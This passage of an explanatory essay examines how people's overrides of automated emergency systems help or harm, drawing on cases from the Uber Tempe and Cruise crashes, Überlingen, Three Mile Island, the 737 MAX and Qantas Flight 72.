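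The safety driver turned the wheel about a second after she looked up, roughly twice as fast as the average driver in the experiment with 5 seconds' warning. The alert gave her 0.2 seconds, which is less than anyone needs to move a hand. Her failure was not watching the road in the five seconds before she looked up, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for removing the second employee who used to ride in the vehicle, and for rarely checking the recordings of its drivers. Bainbridge's 1983 work had already given reason to expect that a person alone on a repetitive test loop would stop watching.

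Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber had already studied this crash in detail, so its claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one. But if the claim is even roughly right, changing the software could have gained more time than any driver could have by reacting faster.

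### Ten seconds under UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 sets rules for cars that drive themselves in their lane on motorways while the person in the driving seat does something else. These are Level 3 systems, so that person must still take over on request. The regulation originally limited them to 60 km/h but has allowed up to 130 km/h since 2023.

When the system is about to reach its limits, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving. The warning must intensify within 4 seconds. If the driver hasn't taken over once 10 seconds have passed since the request, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. It then switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally decelerating at no more than 4 m/s².

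At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres per second, so it travels about 361 metres during the 10 seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. If the driver never responds, the car therefore stops about 524 metres beyond the point where it first alerted them to take over.

No ordinary car sensor can reliably detect a stationary obstacle from that far away. The regulation therefore separates events that the system can plan for from those it can't. For a known event, such as the end of the motorway, the system must issue a takeover request early enough for the car to stop before getting there even if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, such as a sudden downpour, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping the car immediately, so the driver isn't guaranteed the full 10 seconds.

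An imminent collision triggers a separate *emergency manoeuvre*. The regulation treats a collision as imminent if avoiding it would take braking of 5 m/s² or more, and the system must then act by itself. It can brake as hard as the car allows and may also swerve. The driver can still switch the system off, but the system may weaken or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input would itself cause an imminent collision. This is a more cautious form of override than the accelerator push allowed under Regulation 152.

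The division of labour fits the experiments fairly well. Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis, and it matches the time described as adequate in one of the earlier reviews. Some drivers will need longer, but if they miss the deadline, the car makes a controlled stop instead of crashing. The weak point is that the system must first recognise the hazard. In Tempe, the software didn't do so until 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to give a driver ten seconds' warning.

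### The Xiaomi crash in China

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 with driver assistance switched on hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, and three university students died. Roadworks had closed the lane and diverted traffic to the other side of the road. Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data, in whole seconds:

- At 22:44:24 the car, travelling at 116 km/h, warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow down.
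- At 22:44:25 the driver took over, turned the wheel and pressed the brake pedal about a third of the way.
- Between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28 the car hit the barrier. The last speed that Xiaomi could confirm was about 97 km/h.

The driver had between 2 and 4 seconds from warning to impact. At 116 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 65 metres and 4 seconds to stop. Without braking, it covers almost the same distance in 2 seconds. The driver took over within a second or so, faster than most people in the simulators. This was an excellent response by takeover time alone, but the driver then used only part of the available braking.

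This was a Level 2 system, so the driver was supposed to be watching the road throughout and might have seen the roadworks before the car did. About eight minutes earlier, the car had warned that the driver's hands were off the wheel. The developers' choices were also relevant, since Xiaomi said the car's automatic emergency braking reacted to vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but not to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers.

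China's industry ministry called in some 60 carmakers and suppliers on 16 April 2025 and told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do or test unfinished features on customers through software updates. In September 2025 it published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance, planned to apply from 2027, that would require systems to monitor whether drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Neither step makes the final warning come earlier, so any benefit would have to come from more drivers already watching the road when a hazard appears.

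### Acting from a distance

Network delay also slows a remote operator's intervention. If an operator who is already watching needs 2 seconds to respond and the network adds 0.3 seconds in total, the command takes effect after 2.3 seconds. These values are illustrative, and a congested mobile network can be much slower.

| Manoeuvre | Duration | Situation after 2.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h | 1.7 s | Already stopped |
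| Gentle stop at 2 m/s² from 50 km/h | 7 s | 33 km/h, with 22 metres to go |
| Motorway stop at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h | 9 s | 97 km/h, with 90 metres to go |

During the gentle stop, the operator could still tell the vehicle to roll on past a railway crossing. Even with a one-second network delay, the car would be travelling at 28 km/h with about 16 metres left. A short command like "stop after the crossing" tolerates such delays much better than remote steering, because the vehicle carries it out with its own sensors and the operator doesn't have to keep correcting it from old images.

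Most of the 2.3 seconds is the time the operator takes to respond, so a faster network has a limited effect. The calculation also assumes that the operator was already watching this vehicle and knew where it was. An operator who gets a call when the braking starts has to open the camera feed and find out what is happening, and the vehicle will probably have stopped before they can suggest anything.

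## Whether people improve the outcome when they do intervene

People who have enough time to intervene may still intervene badly. On 28 March 1979, a stuck relief valve leaked coolant from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for about two hours. The operators spent much of that time restricting the automatic cooling that would have saved the reactor core.

### Three Mile Island

*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, describes the first minutes of the accident. Emergency water lines were blocked, so the steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. They could no longer remove heat from the reactor, and the coolant heated up and expanded. This raised the water level in the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the coolant under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. Then the pressure dropped sharply, and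 two emergency pumps automatically began injecting about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute.

This was the right response. But the water level in the pressurizer kept rising, and the operators worried that the system was filling up completely. They cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute, according to the President's Commission that investigated the accident. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage.

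John Kemeny, who chaired the commission, explained in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) that operators learned to watch the pressurizer's water level because a high level normally means there is enough water. This rule fails when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer, where the stuck valve was. As the pressure fell, coolant elsewhere began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The gauge therefore showed plenty of water while the reactor was running short of it. The misleading valve light gave the operators another reason to think that nothing was leaking.

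The operators did have a clue, since the pressure was falling while the level rose. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a post on the blog Atomic Insights, argues that they cut the flow because they were trained to, in a situation that the plant's designers hadn't understood. The commission's findings partly support this. The commission wrote that the operators "were conditioned" to maintain the level, and that the US nuclear regulator had focused mostly on large leaks instead of small ones like this.

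The commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the injection alone, even with the valve stuck open. Few accident reports show so clearly what would have happened without the intervention. The accident also shows a limit of the nuclear 30-minute rule, because the operators kept the same wrong diagnosis for much longer than half an hour.

### Two crews over Überlingen

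On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control.

Each aircraft's TCAS unit interrogates the other's transponder, a radio that replies with the aircraft's altitude. The unit works out the distance and closing speed from the replies, and every second it recalculates the time until the aircraft are closest. At this altitude, it calls out "traffic, traffic" when 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds, it issues a *resolution advisory*, usually a spoken instruction to climb or descend.

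The two units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher identification number switches. TCAS chooses the manoeuvre, but the pilots carry it out.

Germany's accident investigators reconstructed the last 50 seconds in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

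| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the crew to descend, and they do | TCAS instructs the crew to climb as the pilot begins to descend |
| 33 | | The copilot points out the instruction to climb; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down |
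| 29 | | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the crew to descend faster | |
| 13 | The crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear it | |
| 8 | | TCAS instructs the crew to climb faster |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

A simplified calculation shows why TCAS can fail when one crew disobeys it. Suppose both aircraft start at the same altitude and the Boeing immediately descends at 1,500 feet per minute, the rate TCAS normally asks for. After 30 seconds, it is 750 feet lower. If the Tupolev obeys TCAS and climbs at the same rate, the aircraft are 1,500 feet apart. If it ignores TCAS and stays level, they are 750 feet apart. If it descends at 1,500 feet per minute, the gap is zero. Manoeuvring against the advisory is therefore much worse than doing nothing, and it becomes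 more dangerous the more closely the other crew follows its own advisory.

The version of TCAS on board could reverse its instructions only under strict conditions meant to prevent too many reversals. One condition was that the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Two aircraft descending together may never meet that condition, and BFU found that the conditions for a reversal didn't arise.

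The controller had less information than TCAS. He was working alone at two workstations while technicians serviced the equipment, and the visual conflict alert was off. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him, but couldn't get through. TCAS didn't automatically send its advisories to the ground, so he didn't know that he was contradicting one. He also told the Tupolev crew that the Boeing was to their right, when it was to their left.

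The Tupolev crew had poor rules for this situation. Their flight manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. One international document said that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory, but another left the choice to their "best judgement and full authority". Albright (2012), a pilot and author, argues in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that many Americans were unfair to put the blame squarely on the Russian crew, because only the US rules clearly told pilots to follow TCAS.

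The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but wrote that here the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". This is a stronger objection to overriding TCAS than that pilots make mistakes, because even an excellent pilot can't see, at night and with half a minute left, which instruction the other crew has received.

### What changed after Überlingen

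In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made disobedience less likely by changing its procedures to tell pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. A later version of TCAS, which Europe has required on airliners since 2015, reduces the risk of a fatal collision when a pilot does disobey, because it can reverse its advisories in more cases where both aircraft are moving in the same direction.

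Clear rules haven't eliminated the problem. In 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. According to a pilots' forum post summarizing the Swiss report (Squawk7777, 2013), one crew followed TCAS at first and then switched to the controller's instructions.

Kuchar and Drumm, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, reported in 2007 on how pilots in the Boston area had responded to advisories to climb in 2005 and 2006. Only 13% of responses were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumes. In another 63%, pilots moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and in 24% they moved in the opposite direction. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe, so we can't treat every deviation as a mistake. But these figures suggest that the Tupolev crew's disobedience was less unusual than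 the accident made it seem.

### The F-16's last-second recovery

Some emergencies leave a person unable to help. A fighter pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness when the acceleration drains blood from the brain, and a distracted pilot may not notice the ground approaching. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over in both cases. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to scan the ground around the aircraft's current and projected position. It rolls the wings level and pulls up hard at the last instant when doing so can still avoid a collision.

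To find that instant, the software has to predict how much height the recovery will use. In a simplified model, an aircraft at constant speed $v$ and dive angle $\gamma$, pulling up with acceleration $a$ towards the centre of its curve, loses a height of

$$h = \frac{v^2(1-\cos\gamma)}{a}$$

The aircraft, diving at 45 degrees and 652 knots (335 m/s), loses about 840 metres before a 4 g pull levels it out. Each second of delay before the pull adds another 237 metres to the loss. The real system also needs time to roll the aircraft upright and a margin for errors in the map and the prediction.

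Auto GCAS waits until the last instant because earlier systems had failed partly by acting too soon. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 previously had six warning systems, yet its accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. A warning couldn't save an unconscious pilot, and pilots who found the warnings premature ignored them or switched them off. The developers of Auto GCAS therefore wanted it to be "nuisance free". A pilot who meant to pull up would normally have started by the last instant, so the system rarely has to determine whether the pilot is in control.

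The pilot can still cancel the recovery. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* mentions an override function, which pilots operate with a paddle switch on the control stick. Overriding the system makes sense if the map is wrong or the pilot is manoeuvring near the ground on purpose. An unconscious pilot, who most needs the protection, is unlikely to press the switch by accident.

Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, describes how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot who had blacked out. His F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet while an instructor called on him to pull up. Auto GCAS began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The instructor's intervention was correct and timely, but it depended on the student, who couldn't hear him.

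Test crews recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system, and it had saved four pilots. Lockheed Martin later counted ten pilots and nine aircraft saved, according to Defence Blog.

The system's record of false activations is much less clear. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes adjustments to the predicted trajectory and the altitude buffers, partly to make nuisance recoveries less likely. But the tallies from service count only saves, and testing "without a failure" doesn't show that the system never pulls up unnecessarily in service. The saves are strong evidence that the system can rescue incapacitated pilots, but we can't use them to calculate how often an override is justified.

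### Leaving Autoland switched on

Garmin Autoland, a system for smaller aircraft, gives people much more time to think. It picks an airport, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways to activate it. A pilot or passenger can press a button. If the aircraft flies erratically, the system can stabilise it, check whether the pilot responds and take over if there is no response. It can also take over after an automatic emergency descent, which starts when the cabin loses pressure.

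The designers of Garmin's Autoland expected people to activate or cancel it by mistake, and made both errors reversible. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) says people have up to 10 seconds to cancel after pressing the button, depending on the aircraft, and 2 minutes after an automatic activation. They can also cancel at any time after that by pressing the autopilot button or the red disconnect button on the control yoke. AOPA's *Hands Off* adds that a message then explains how to switch Autoland back on, in case a passenger disconnected it by mistake.

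Autoland's first reported emergency use came on 20 December 2025. Two pilots were flying an otherwise empty King Air from Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. They put on oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and Autoland engaged automatically. The aircraft flew to an airport near Denver and landed safely.

Both pilots were conscious. In a statement quoted by AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), their company's chief executive said they left the system on because of cloud, icing, mountains and the unknown cause of the pressure loss. They monitored it and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. He also mentioned its "binary (all-or-nothing) function", which meant they couldn't keep the automatic landing while turning off the parts they didn't need.

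The drawback was that the system falsely broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated. A nearby pilot heard one of the crew on the emergency frequency, but only briefly. Controllers treated the aircraft as out of radio contact and closed the airport to other traffic. More granular controls might have let the pilots correct the message without giving up the automatic landing.

The pilots probably made a reasonable choice, but we can't tell whether it improved the outcome. Two conscious pilots with oxygen might have landed just as safely by hand. The account also comes from their employer, which had an interest in presenting their decision as careful. According to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026), this was still the only recorded real-world activation as of October 2026, although more than 2,500 aircraft had the system.

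Pilots also have good reasons to keep watching. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that Autoland doesn't detect other aircraft, doesn't respond to TCAS advisories, and won't abandon a landing if something blocks the runway. A conscious pilot who sees a vehicle on the runway should take over, because the system can't use that information.

### The remote assistant and the school bus

A remote assistant for the robotaxi company Waymo also had more than half a second to decide, but caused a traffic violation after the car had correctly stopped. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped, as state law requires, for a school bus facing the other way. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out.

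NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an error by a remote assistant in Michigan. The car sent the assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The investigators hadn't yet determined the probable cause, and they don't explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

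The software also had faults. Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles the previous month, after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company described a fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. On 12 January the car was already in the safer state, and one wrong answer from a person was enough to take it out of that state, even though asking for help seems sensible given the software's record.

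The company could have made this harder, for example by requiring a second assistant to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. One assistant could still have been enough to keep the car stopped, because wrongly identifying a school bus would have briefly delayed an empty car, while wrongly ruling one out could have killed a child.

Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, also passed the same bus. This doesn't excuse the assistant, but it weakens the argument that an ordinary driver in the car would have prevented the violation.

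Remote assistants can help more when they do something that the car's response doesn't cover. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car braked but still struck a student who had run out between vehicles. A remote assistant couldn't have improved the braking. After the collision, however, an assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

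### What separates helpful interventions from harmful ones

At Three Mile Island, over Überlingen and in Austin, people weakened or reversed a response that was already working. The nuclear rule against weakening a working safety system guards against such mistakes, but the same rule in a car would also stop a driver from cancelling braking triggered by a plastic bag.

A better test is whether the person has relevant information that the system lacks. A pilot who sees a truck on the runway does, and so does a driver who recognises the plastic bag. The operators at Three Mile Island thought they did, but the gauge they relied on no longer indicated what they had learned it did. A person's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have such information. Before weakening a protection, a person should ideally have a second, independent sign that it is wrong, and they should then watch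 the effects so that they can restore it if necessary.

Even good information may not be enough if others rely on the automatic response. A driver alone on an empty road can cancel automatic braking without affecting anyone else, but a pilot who defies TCAS departs from a manoeuvre coordinated with another aircraft, whose crew can't see the change. Anyone who overrides such a response needs a way to tell the others before the change takes effect.

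### Why accidents are a biased sample

These cases can show how interventions go wrong, but not how often. Investigators study crashes and near misses, but they rarely hear about a driver who accelerates out of a false braking event. Suppose people intervene 1,000 times, and 100 of the interventions do harm. If investigators write up half of the harmful ones but only 1% of the other 900, their files contain 50 harmful cases and 9 others. About 85% of the interventions in the files did harm, compared with 10% of all interventions. These numbers are invented, but some bias of this kind is almost unavoidable.

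Cases in which people obey the system can also attract little attention. Büro für Flugunfalluntersuchungen's *Schlussbericht BER1315/HLX3680*, a nine-page Swiss report, describes two airliners whose crews climbed and descended as TCAS advised and reported this by radio. Far fewer people have heard of them than of the Überlingen crews. The 2001 near-collision of two Japanese airliners, which Albright considers nearly identical to Überlingen, is also less well known, although the planes carried 677 people.

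The bias doesn't always make people look worse. In the 737 MAX crashes, the pilots were right to try to counteract the automation. Manufacturers also have reasons to publicise cases where the machine prevented an accident, and a person might have resolved some of those emergencies a moment later.

Researchers can reduce the bias by recording every activation, as Kuchar and Drumm did for one region, instead of starting from the accidents. For automatic braking, they would need to know how often drivers cancel it, what was in front of the car, and what would probably have happened if they hadn't. They could then replace the invented values in the earlier inequality for when an override helps overall, which they can't do using only three famous failures.

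## Whether developers can foresee the emergencies they program for

Sometimes the programmed response causes the harm or makes it worse, as it did in San Francisco in 2023, in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, on a Qantas flight in 2008 and probably at Chernobyl in 1986. This sample is as biased as the sample of failed interventions, but investigators have described these cases in enough detail to work out what the developers missed and whether they could have known about it.

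### The robotaxi that pulled over with a person underneath

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, drove through a junction in San Francisco on a green light, with a Nissan in the lane to its left. On the far side, a woman crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal had walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

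The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash from the robotaxi's data, in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly. Their predicted paths pointed to a collision nearly two seconds before it happened, but the software only checked whether either path would cross the robotaxi's own. The robotaxi sped up from about 15 mph to 19 mph. The woman landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that this was also the last moment when braking could have avoided contact. The robotaxi sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

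Exponent concluded that the robotaxi may not have been able to avoid this collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either. Koopman (2024) is more critical in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pointing out that the robotaxi kept accelerating while the woman was still in its own lane because it predicted that she would be gone in time. He adds that some drivers would have reacted to the danger in the next lane. It is reasonable to expect a system to slow down for a person stranded in traffic a few feet away, even if braking the instant she landed is a lot to ask.

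The robotaxi's next action is harder to defend. Cruise's collision detection system estimated where the car had been hit and how badly, and used this to choose a response. It relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when the woman was so close that the lidars could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The system therefore recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the programmed response to this side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane.

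The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath, and started moving again a twentieth of a second later. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it drove on to reach another stopping place. One of its cameras showed her legs the whole time, but it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Her legs made a wheel slip, which caused the robotaxi's self-monitoring to register a fault and bring it to a final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

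Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, had almost no chance to prevent this. According to Koopman, they connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving again. According to an employee's notes, one assistant saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and heard bumps, and another saw the car pulling over. The lawyers who investigated for Cruise couldn't interview either assistant to check. An assistant who connected after 5 seconds and needed 2.3 seconds, as in the earlier remote-operator example, could have stopped the car at 7.3 seconds at the earliest, when it was already slowing down because of the slipping wheel.

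### When to stay put and when to pull over

A robotaxi bumped by another car on a busy road should usually get out of the way, because if it stays, someone may drive into it or it may block an ambulance. But if a person may be under or against the car, it should stay where it is, because any movement can make the injuries worse. Cruise's developers knew that both situations occur. According to the recall notice published by NHTSA, the car would pull out of traffic after many collisions and remain stationary after others, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

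Let $q$ be the probability that someone is under or against the car, $M$ the harm of moving if someone is, and $W$ the harm of standing in the road. Moving is better on average only if

$$qM < W$$

Suppose that dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a city lane for half a minute. The car should then move only if it is more than 99.99% sure that nobody is there. Blocking a lane is much worse on a motorway at night, so the car can move with less certainty. The ratio is invented, but any plausible one for a city street would have kept Cruise's car in place, because the car had just hit an object that its software couldn't classify and had then lost track of.

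In a city, $W$ also starts small and grows with time, so a car loses little by standing still while somebody looks through its cameras. Koopman recommends waiting like this after any detected collision. He suggests that Cruise's developers may have preferred to keep the car moving because the public had criticized robotaxis for getting stranded in traffic. If so, they reduced a frequent nuisance but accepted the risk of a rare, terrible injury, perhaps without noticing the tradeoff.

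Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October 2023, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, and recalled 950 vehicles in November to update their software. NHTSA records that Cruise had already sent the update to its human-supervised test cars, and that the driverless cars would get it before they returned to service. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that Cruise never regained its California permit to operate without a human driver, so nobody learned how well the new response would have worked there.

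To prepare for the accident, Cruise's developers only had to ask what the car should do when it has hit something and doesn't know where that object or person is now. They didn't have to imagine the Nissan or the exact sequence of events, which was unlikely. Cruise staff used words like "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car should have kept track of the woman, and the chief executive reportedly called the accident an "edge case". Exponent, whose assessment of the car was otherwise fairly favorable, wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact of some sort and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

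### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

The engines of the Boeing 737 MAX are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS turned the stabiliser (the large horizontal surface on the tail) to push the nose down. MCAS had a trigger, a decision rule and an action, like any fixed emergency response, although Boeing thought of it as a handling aid and not as stall protection.

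In its first version, MCAS could turn the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only if the load factor was also high. During development, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where it needed up to 2.5 degrees to have the same effect and a high load factor could no longer serve as a second condition. A single angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger it. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

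On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain raised it again with the trim switches on his control wheel. The switches only interrupted MCAS, which could start again five seconds after he released them because the reading was still false. Indonesia's accident investigators found that this happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

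Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds, in line with guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. MCAS turned the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees within ten. According to a US House committee that investigated the crashes, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

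Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system, activated when it shouldn't. It therefore rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and that rating allowed the system to rely on a single sensor. Carmakers have a similar incentive under the safety standard ISO 26262 to overestimate how well drivers will cope.

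A good test could have exposed Boeing's mistaken assumption. In 2019, the NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unwanted MCAS movements in a simulator, but hadn't simulated the sensor failure that would cause them. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The Lion Air crew therefore had to handle several problems at once instead of the single one Boeing had simulated. Calvert and colleagues noted that the crew also didn't know MCAS existed.

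The pilots did have a working override, two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The day before, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They used the switches, reportedly after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggested it, and landed safely.

On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 cut power to the electric stabiliser trim about 35 seconds after MCAS first pushed the nose down. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the stabiliser back by hand. They appear to have restored the power so they could use the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

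Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter by pulling on the column. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 and required pilots to train for these failures in a simulator. Most of these changes would be sensible even if nobody knew why a sensor might fail.

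### How false data got through the filter on Qantas Flight 72

Comparing sensors isn't always enough. The Airbus A330 on Qantas Flight 72 had three independent sources of angle-of-attack data, and two of them were correct throughout. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's accident investigators, describes how the third began sending brief false values while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet on 7 October 2008. Two minutes later, the flight computers pushed the nose down to counter a stall that wasn't happening.

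The computers normally averaged two of the three values, and had a filter to keep out spikes:

1. If one of the two values differed too much from the median of all three, the computers ignored the live data and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the difference lasted for more than a second, they rejected that source for the rest of the flight.
3. If it was shorter than that, they went back to the live data at the end of the 1.2 seconds.

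A single short spike ended before the computers resumed using live data, and a long one led them to reject the source. But if another spike came 1.2 seconds after a short one, it arrived just as the computers resumed using live data, and they used it. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the investigators' finding that the method was otherwise "generally very effective".

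The command lasted less than 2 seconds, but FlightGlobal reports that it threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt to the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers. A second, weaker command followed almost three minutes later. The captain pulled back on his sidestick during the first command, but said the aircraft initially didn't respond. Even with full authority, he would have had to notice, understand and reverse the movement within 2 seconds.

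This is the hardest of the four cases to blame on careless development. Investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. The ATSB identified two other flights with similar false data, but neither had an upset. The developers had considered spikes in the early 1990s and built a filter for them, but they hadn't fully considered what many spikes in quick succession could do. An engineer could have found the gap by feeding the filter artificial spikes at every possible interval, but would first have had to think of that test.

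Australian Aviation reports that investigators never found out what started the spikes. Airbus could still redesign the filter to block the same pattern in future. Similarly, people didn't need to know about the flight computers for their seat belts to protect them.

### A shutdown that first added power

At 1:23:40 am on 26 April 1986, an operator at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant pressed the emergency shutdown button of reactor 4. This drove nearly all the control rods into the reactor core, which the protection system could also do automatically. The rods absorb neutrons, which slows the chain reaction, but in this reactor inserting them could briefly speed it up.

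Most rods had a piece of graphite about 4.5 metres long hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with about 1.25 metres of water above and below it. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. When the rod started to move down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel, so the chain reaction there sped up before the absorber could reach it. The rods moved at about 0.4 metres per second, so the graphite took roughly three seconds to replace the 1.25 metres of water below it.

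The effect was harmless when enough rods were already partly inserted. That night, the operators had withdrawn almost all of them while preparing a test at low power. About three seconds after the operator pressed the shutdown button, alarms showed that the power was rising too fast, and within a few more seconds the reactor exploded. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in its 1992 report INSAG-7 that the shutdown may well have been the decisive contribution to the explosion. The group was cautious because the reactor had other dangerous features, above all a tendency to gain power when its cooling water boiled. An override would not have helped, since the operators had no other way to shut the reactor down quickly.

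Chernobyl's designers knew before the 1986 accident that inserting the control rods to shut down the reactor could briefly increase its power. Engineers had measured this effect in 1983 during start-up tests at Ignalina, a Lithuanian plant with reactors of the same family. According to INSAG-7, the chief designers told other plants about it and said they would modify the rods and limit how many could be fully withdrawn, but they didn't follow through. They apparently thought the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur. The operators had a rule about the minimum number of rods to keep in the core, but nobody had told them that the shutdown system depended on it. After the accident, engineers changed the rods, added fixed absorbers and made the shutdown faster.

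### Four ways to get a response wrong

| What went wrong | Clearest case | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trigger: the response starts although the danger isn't there | Qantas 72, and the single sensor on the 737 MAX | Feeding false data into the system, one sensor at a time and in awkward patterns |
| Wrong action for the situation: something has happened, but the response makes it worse | Cruise | Testing the response from its worst starting conditions, such as a person under the car |
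| Wrong assumption about people: the design depends on somebody reacting faster or better than people do | 737 MAX | Trials with ordinary users who face every alarm that the failure would cause |
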